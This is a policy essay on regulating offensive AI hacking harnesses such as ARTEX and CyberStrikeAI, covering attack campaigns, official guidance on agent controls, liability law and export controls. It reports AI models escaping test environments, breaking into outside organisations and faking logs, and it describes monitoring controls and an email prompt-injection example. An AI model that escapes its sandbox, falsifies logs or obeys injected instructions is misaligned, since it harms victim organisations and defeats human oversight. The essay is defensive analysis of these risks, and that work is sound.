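A rule that only required a person to be in charge of AI agents would miss most known attacks. According to iTnews, a group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to China began using ARTEX on 17 October. The group targeted more than 200 organisations in less than two weeks, and CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers went on to work inside nine of them. A human operator gave the agents instructions in Mandarin, so the group would have complied with such a rule.

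Official advice on human oversight is mostly meant to make organisations' own agents safer, rather than to limit attackers' use of agents. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes recommendations from the intelligence and cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies want organisations that use agents in defence and critical infrastructure to introduce them gradually, monitor them and keep people accountable for them. This should prevent accidents and make agents harder to hijack, but the guidance does not apply to anyone outside those organisations.

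### The October 2026 controls

The US guidance that defined control incidents also contains a detailed official list of technical controls for agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends that organisations training or testing highly capable agents:

- give each agent access only to the information, systems and tools that its task requires;
- tell the agent clearly what it may and may not do;
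- use machines that they discard after each job, where possible, and restrict how agents communicate with each other;
- limit network access, with an allowlist where possible, and send any traffic through a monitored gateway;
- block the ways an agent could copy its own weights or run a model where nobody is watching;
- build a fast way to stop an agent;
- expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in these controls often, and test the controls before relying on them.

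Later practices apply once an agent is running. National Law Review (2026) lists time-stamped logs that resist tampering, monitors that agents can't reach, and "canaries", traps that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area. Before restarting anything after an incident, the organisation should check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did.

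Monitoring and protected logs could have limited the Hugging Face breach. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) explains that OpenAI's test environment had a single link to the outside, through another company's software. The models found a flaw in that software on 9 July and reached the internet, then broke into Hugging Face two days later. Someone watching that link would have had two days to notice. Some of the agents also faked logs, which would have been harder if the logs had been kept out of their reach.

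The case also shows a weakness in allowlists. OpenAI had already restricted the network, and the models attacked the software that enforced the restriction. The agencies seem to have learned from this, as they tell organisations to assume that agents will find such flaws. Anthropic's July incidents had a simpler cause. According to Mondaq, a configuration error left some test environments connected to the internet, although the models' instructions said they had no access. The models got into the systems of three organisations, two of which hadn't noticed. Testing for internet access from inside the environments beforehand would probably have revealed the error.

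None of these controls would have hindered Vapor Panda, because the attacker operated the agent. A rule limiting an agent to what its task requires would permit access to the victims' networks, since breaking into them was the task. The attacker would also write the allowlist and put the victims on it. Logs might help investigators if the attacker is careless. Shivam (2026) reports in *ARTEX explained* that the security company Check Point got into the databases of ten badly configured ARTEX installations, but investigators cannot count on attackers making that mistake.

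The controls do hinder an attacker who wants to take over someone else's agent. For example, a company's assistant might read an email containing a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. If the assistant can read messages and draft replies but can't send anything, the attack fails even if the model tries to follow the instruction.

A design rule on credentials can also stop a deliberate attacker. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a group using ARTEX to steal access keys for AI models, then using those keys to pay for more theft. Writing in TechRadar, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga recommends giving each agent its own narrow credential that expires quickly and that the company can cancel. A key that works for an hour on one system is of little use to a thief. The article also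 criticises the October guidance for leaving credentials and identity out of the layers it tells organisations to monitor. This criticism seems fair, since a company can check what an agent reports doing against the records of the systems it logged in to.

Agent identifiers could help in a similar way. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports that several American banks can't tell whether an agent opening an account page works for the customer or for a thief. If legitimate agents carried proof of a customer's permission, a bank could refuse agents without it, including those of criminals who leave identifiers off. Criminals would then have to steal a valid identifier or make the agent look like a person using a browser, which banks already try to detect. Identifiers would protect accounts at banks that check them, but not a server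 with an unpatched flaw, which runs an attacker's code without checking who sent it.

### Who is responsible for a harness

The EU AI Act assigns duties by role. The main roles are the provider, who develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses a system professionally. Riegler and colleagues argue that none of the Act's roles clearly fits someone who builds a harness around another company's model.

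The Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to the model's provider. Someone who modifies a model can become its provider, but under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the modification must generally use more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Building a harness uses no training computation because it doesn't change the model's weights. A person could therefore turn a harmless model into an effective hacking agent without approaching the threshold.

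A harness builder might instead count as the provider of an AI system, which includes the software around the model. Riegler and colleagues see three problems with this route:

- A provider's duties begin when it puts a system on the market or into service, and many companies build harnesses only for their own tests.
- The rule that makes a modifier responsible for a system assumes that the original was a high-risk system already on the market. That category depends mostly on a system's intended use, such as hiring or running a power grid, and an open-weight model for general use may not belong to it.
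- Companies that build a general-purpose model into their own product have fairly light duties, which mostly concern information and not tests of hacking ability.

They propose that whoever assembles a system, controls it and can foresee what it will do should have to assess its abilities. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already applies a similar idea to manufacturers, who must check any component from someone else that they build into a product, even if it is free software, and remain responsible for the security of the whole product.

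The paper concedes that attackers won't comply with the duty, and says restrictions on models remain necessary for anyone who would ignore it. The duty applies to people who report hacking scores or rely on them, such as testers, companies that combine models with other software, and buyers. It is meant to make those scores accurate. On this reading, a volunteer who publishes a harness without making claims about its performance would apparently have no duty.

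The proposal could still reduce attacks indirectly. If an integrator found that a good harness made an open-weight model dangerous, the model's developer could hold back the weights of the next version. Software makers could also learn which kinds of flaw to fix first. But the proposal doesn't create a channel for sending the results to those companies.

Matias and Zhang would define risky AI by how independently it acts, where people use it and which tools it has. These criteria would cover harnesses, but also a very large number of other products. By early 2026 people had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and about half of the downloaded ones were for use in unconstrained environments. To make the rule enforceable, a regulator would need to narrow it considerably, perhaps to agents with tools made for breaking into systems.

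In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already makes deliberate hacking a crime, whatever software the hacker uses. Mondaq suggests that the Act's provision on reckless damage might also apply to a company that turns off a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to a network. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the existing law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. The bill would also make developers criminally and civilly liable if they don't build in reasonable safeguards when they know, or have reason to know, that their agent can hack.

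The part about developers could apply to harness authors, but it would be hard to apply to tools made for security testing. Such a tool is supposed to break into systems, so a court would have to decide what counts as a reasonable safeguard. Checking that the user controls the target might qualify, but if the author published the code for free, any user could remove the check. American courts would also struggle to reach an author abroad, such as ARTEX's author. The news site The Record identified that person as a Chinese security engineer, according to The Vanguard USA.

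### Keeping offensive agents on test networks

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, propose letting defenders build strong offensive agents but confining them. They argue that skilled labour used to be scarce, so attackers either concentrated on a few valuable targets or used crude tools on thousands. An agent can tailor an attack to each of thousands of small targets, so attackers can profit even if few attacks succeed. The researchers conclude that defenders need to find out what such agents can do before criminals do, since safeguards don't bind attackers who run open-weight models.

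Under the proposal, developers would rank each version of an offensive agent by its measured ability and release it only to users cleared for that rank. The strongest agents would run only on audited cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of real systems that record everything the agent does. Developers would use those records to produce patches, tests and defence-only agents, which they could release to everyone.

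Restrictions on agent design would bind AI developers and security firms. They would reduce attacks by helping defenders fix flaws and by keeping the best offensive agents out of criminals' hands, but they wouldn't hinder attackers who build their own agents. The paper makes this point about existing safeguards, and it also applies to the restrictions the paper proposes.

Strict limits on agent design would greatly hinder defenders. Penetration testers work on a client's real network to find forgotten servers and weak passwords, because a copy contains only the weaknesses that its builders knew about or reproduced by accident. An exception for systems whose owners have agreed to the test would preserve this work, but developers would then have to verify permission, which they already find difficult.

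Ranges can also fail, as OpenAI's did in July. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at AISI, although it didn't try to breach other companies' websites. Concentrating the strongest offensive agents on ranges makes sense only if those ranges are more secure than the ones that failed. A "defence-only" agent that explains flaws would still be partly dual-use.

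### What happened when authors withdrew their harnesses

Nobody has banned the publication of offensive harnesses, but two of the best known are no longer available on their official sites because of misuse. Their history gives some idea of what effect a ban could have.

ARTEX appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. It supplies a planner, tools and a shared record of discoveries, and users connect a model of their choice. Attackers were using it by August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that one campaign took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Another compromised ConnectWise, which sells backup services, and gave the attackers access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. ARTEX's developer, who said the tool was only for authorised testing,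 took the code down on 8 October.

Vapor Panda started using ARTEX nine days later. Copies, adapted versions and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO were still circulating. On 5 November the internet-scanning company Censys reported 1,465 machines with an ARTEX control panel open to the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026). About 650 of these were in two blocks of identical machines, leaving roughly 815 that looked separate. On 23 November the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that monitors internet threats, counted more than 4,200 servers running offensive AI frameworks, of which 87 percent, or about 3,650, ran ARTEX.

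These counts don't prove that use grew after the withdrawal, because the two organisations may have counted different things. Some of the servers also belong to legitimate testers. But taking down the original didn't end the use of ARTEX, and no count from before 8 October is available to show whether it slowed the spread.

The Hacker News' *Open-Source CyberStrikeAI Deployed in AI-Driven FortiGate Attacks Across 55 Countries* (2026) reports that an attacker used the other harness, CyberStrikeAI, in a campaign that compromised more than 600 firewalls. The security company Team Cymru saw it running at 21 internet addresses between 20 January and 26 February. By late November, Shadowserver counted it on roughly 250 servers, although the two counts also used different methods. The security company ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI in September and withdrew the free version on 26 November, citing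 attackers' use of such tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Creator Shuts Down Open-Source AI Offensive Framework* says ThreatBook still sells an enterprise edition to verified companies and can revoke a customer's access.

ThreatBook also benefits commercially from no longer offering the tool for free. But its arrangement applies verified access to harnesses, and a seller that knows its customers can cut off dishonest ones. It is too early to tell whether withdrawing the free tool has reduced attacks, and ThreatBook warned users about copies appearing elsewhere.

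Both withdrawals came after attackers had adopted the tools. Attackers have also moved quickly with earlier harnesses. SC Media's *HexStrike AI pentesting framework abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities* (2025) describes criminals discussing how to use HexStrike AI about two weeks after the release of a new version. A ban would therefore have to prevent publication. Either someone would have to examine security code before its developer could share it, or the penalties would have to be severe enough to make developers examine it themselves.

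### Export controls and hacking-tool laws

Governments have restricted hacking software before. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries to control exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. In December 2013 its members extended these controls to systems and software for creating, operating or delivering "intrusion software", meaning programs that evade a computer's defences to take data or change how it runs. The main aim was to stop companies selling spyware to repressive governments.

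The wording was broad enough to worry the people who find and report flaws. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in 2015, security companies and researchers objected that they might need a licence to tell a foreign colleague about a vulnerability. That year, legal uncertainty over the controls led Hewlett-Packard to pull out of a phone-hacking contest in Japan, where researchers win prizes for finding flaws that the makers then fix. In 2017 the members exempted technical information exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to incidents. The American rule took effect only in 2022, with further exemptions for defensive work.

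Export controls have had some effect on companies that sell spyware. Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a spyware maker, in 2016. German prosecutors charged former managers of FinFisher in 2023 with supplying surveillance software to Turkey without a licence. But the trade continues, and in 2025 spyware vendors topped Google's list of groups exploiting zero-days, ahead of states, according to the Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching*. The article predicts that AI will make spyware cheaper to develop, which would weaken sanctions on vendors and let more governments build their own.

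The main gap in these controls is that the Wassenaar rules exempt software that is already public. This leaves out a harness like ARTEX, even though it might well meet the description of software for operating intrusion software. A company might need a licence to sell a closed harness abroad, but a volunteer can give away similar code without one. Members could remove the exemption, but the rules would then cover much of the free software that defenders use every day. ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI also both seem to come from China, which isn't a member.

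Since 2007, section 202c of Germany's Criminal Code has made it an offence to produce, obtain or distribute a program whose purpose is to commit certain hacking crimes. Some researchers reacted before any court had interpreted the section. The developer of KisMAC, a program for testing wireless networks, stopped work on it in the summer of 2007 and blamed the law. Other developers then took over the project.

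Germany's Federal Constitutional Court narrowed the law in 2009, holding that it doesn't cover a program just because criminals could use it, or even because it suits them particularly well. The author must have created or modified the program intending that someone commit an offence with it, and this intention must be outwardly visible. Dual-use tools are therefore legal. ARTEX would probably be legal too if, as its author says, he intended it for authorised testing. A prosecutor could still charge someone who sold a harness by advertising victims' data, but that person would usually be guilty of other offences.

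On 16 October, China proposed its own export restrictions on 40 technologies and immediately required companies to register exports of them, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that the draft would ban exports of agents designed for settings such as national defence and critical infrastructure. Technology that lets AI write and modify malicious code on its own could also be controlled, according to *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* in Global Times, a state newspaper. But the commerce ministry said that technology already public through open-source release would be exempt. This would presumably include ARTEX, which was public for about three months before the draft.

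The draft may already have affected models. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot have since released models with reduced hacking abilities, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. The draft probably encouraged this, but it may not be the only reason, because another Chinese developer, Z.AI, was already running security reviews before it released a model in August. If the restraint lasts, future harnesses will have weaker open models to work with, though the models ARTEX users already have won't change.

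### Unskilled attackers and commercial agents

Restrictions on harnesses make the most sense if few attackers can build one. The FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill run complicated attacks on several targets at once. iTnews reported that Google's Rohit Nambiar called ARTEX users "skids", slang for people who run tools that others have written. Without ARTEX, many of them would have had to wait for another free harness or attack fewer victims. Check Point found large campaigns that cost only a few hundred dollars, although the agents often failed and sometimes reported successes that hadn't happened.

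Skilled groups also use free harnesses. Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to a group aligned with the Chinese state. That group and Vapor Panda could presumably have written their own software, but using ARTEX must have saved them some effort. A ban that kept such tools off the internet would therefore make more work for them, if only a few weeks' worth.

Commercial agents are easier to restrict, because the company that makes one can change it for every user. The company could make its agent ask for evidence of permission before scanning an outside network, and a regulator could fine a company that didn't. Some real attackers would face this check, since investigators have found Claude Code in the espionage campaign and among the tools of the PHP attackers.

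However, changing commercial agents such as Claude Code wouldn't affect attackers who bypass them and connect their own harness directly to a model. ARTEX works with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and with any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface. A closed model's safeguards apply whatever harness the customer uses. But the FBI found that attackers using ARTEX mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which were cheap and fairly capable and had no visible safeguards against requests presented as penetration tests.

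Building a harness also takes less skill than it used to, because a strong coding model can write or improve one for somebody who couldn't do it alone. A ban on publishing harnesses would therefore have delayed unskilled attackers more in 2025 than it would in 2027. States and organised criminals would still build their own, as the espionage group did.

The benefits of a general ban on publishing offensive harnesses therefore seem too small to justify its drawbacks. It would delay the least skilled attackers for perhaps some months, and the precedents suggest that it would either drive away honest researchers or contain an exemption wide enough to let tools like ARTEX through. Narrower rules would do less harm. Governments could require companies that sell offensive harnesses to verify their customers and cut off those who misuse the product, as ThreatBook says it does. They could also require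 makers of ordinary agents to ship them with narrow permissions and short-lived credentials, which would make the agents harder to hijack and stolen keys less useful. Attackers could still use the free copies of ARTEX, so the organisations they target would still need to patch their systems.
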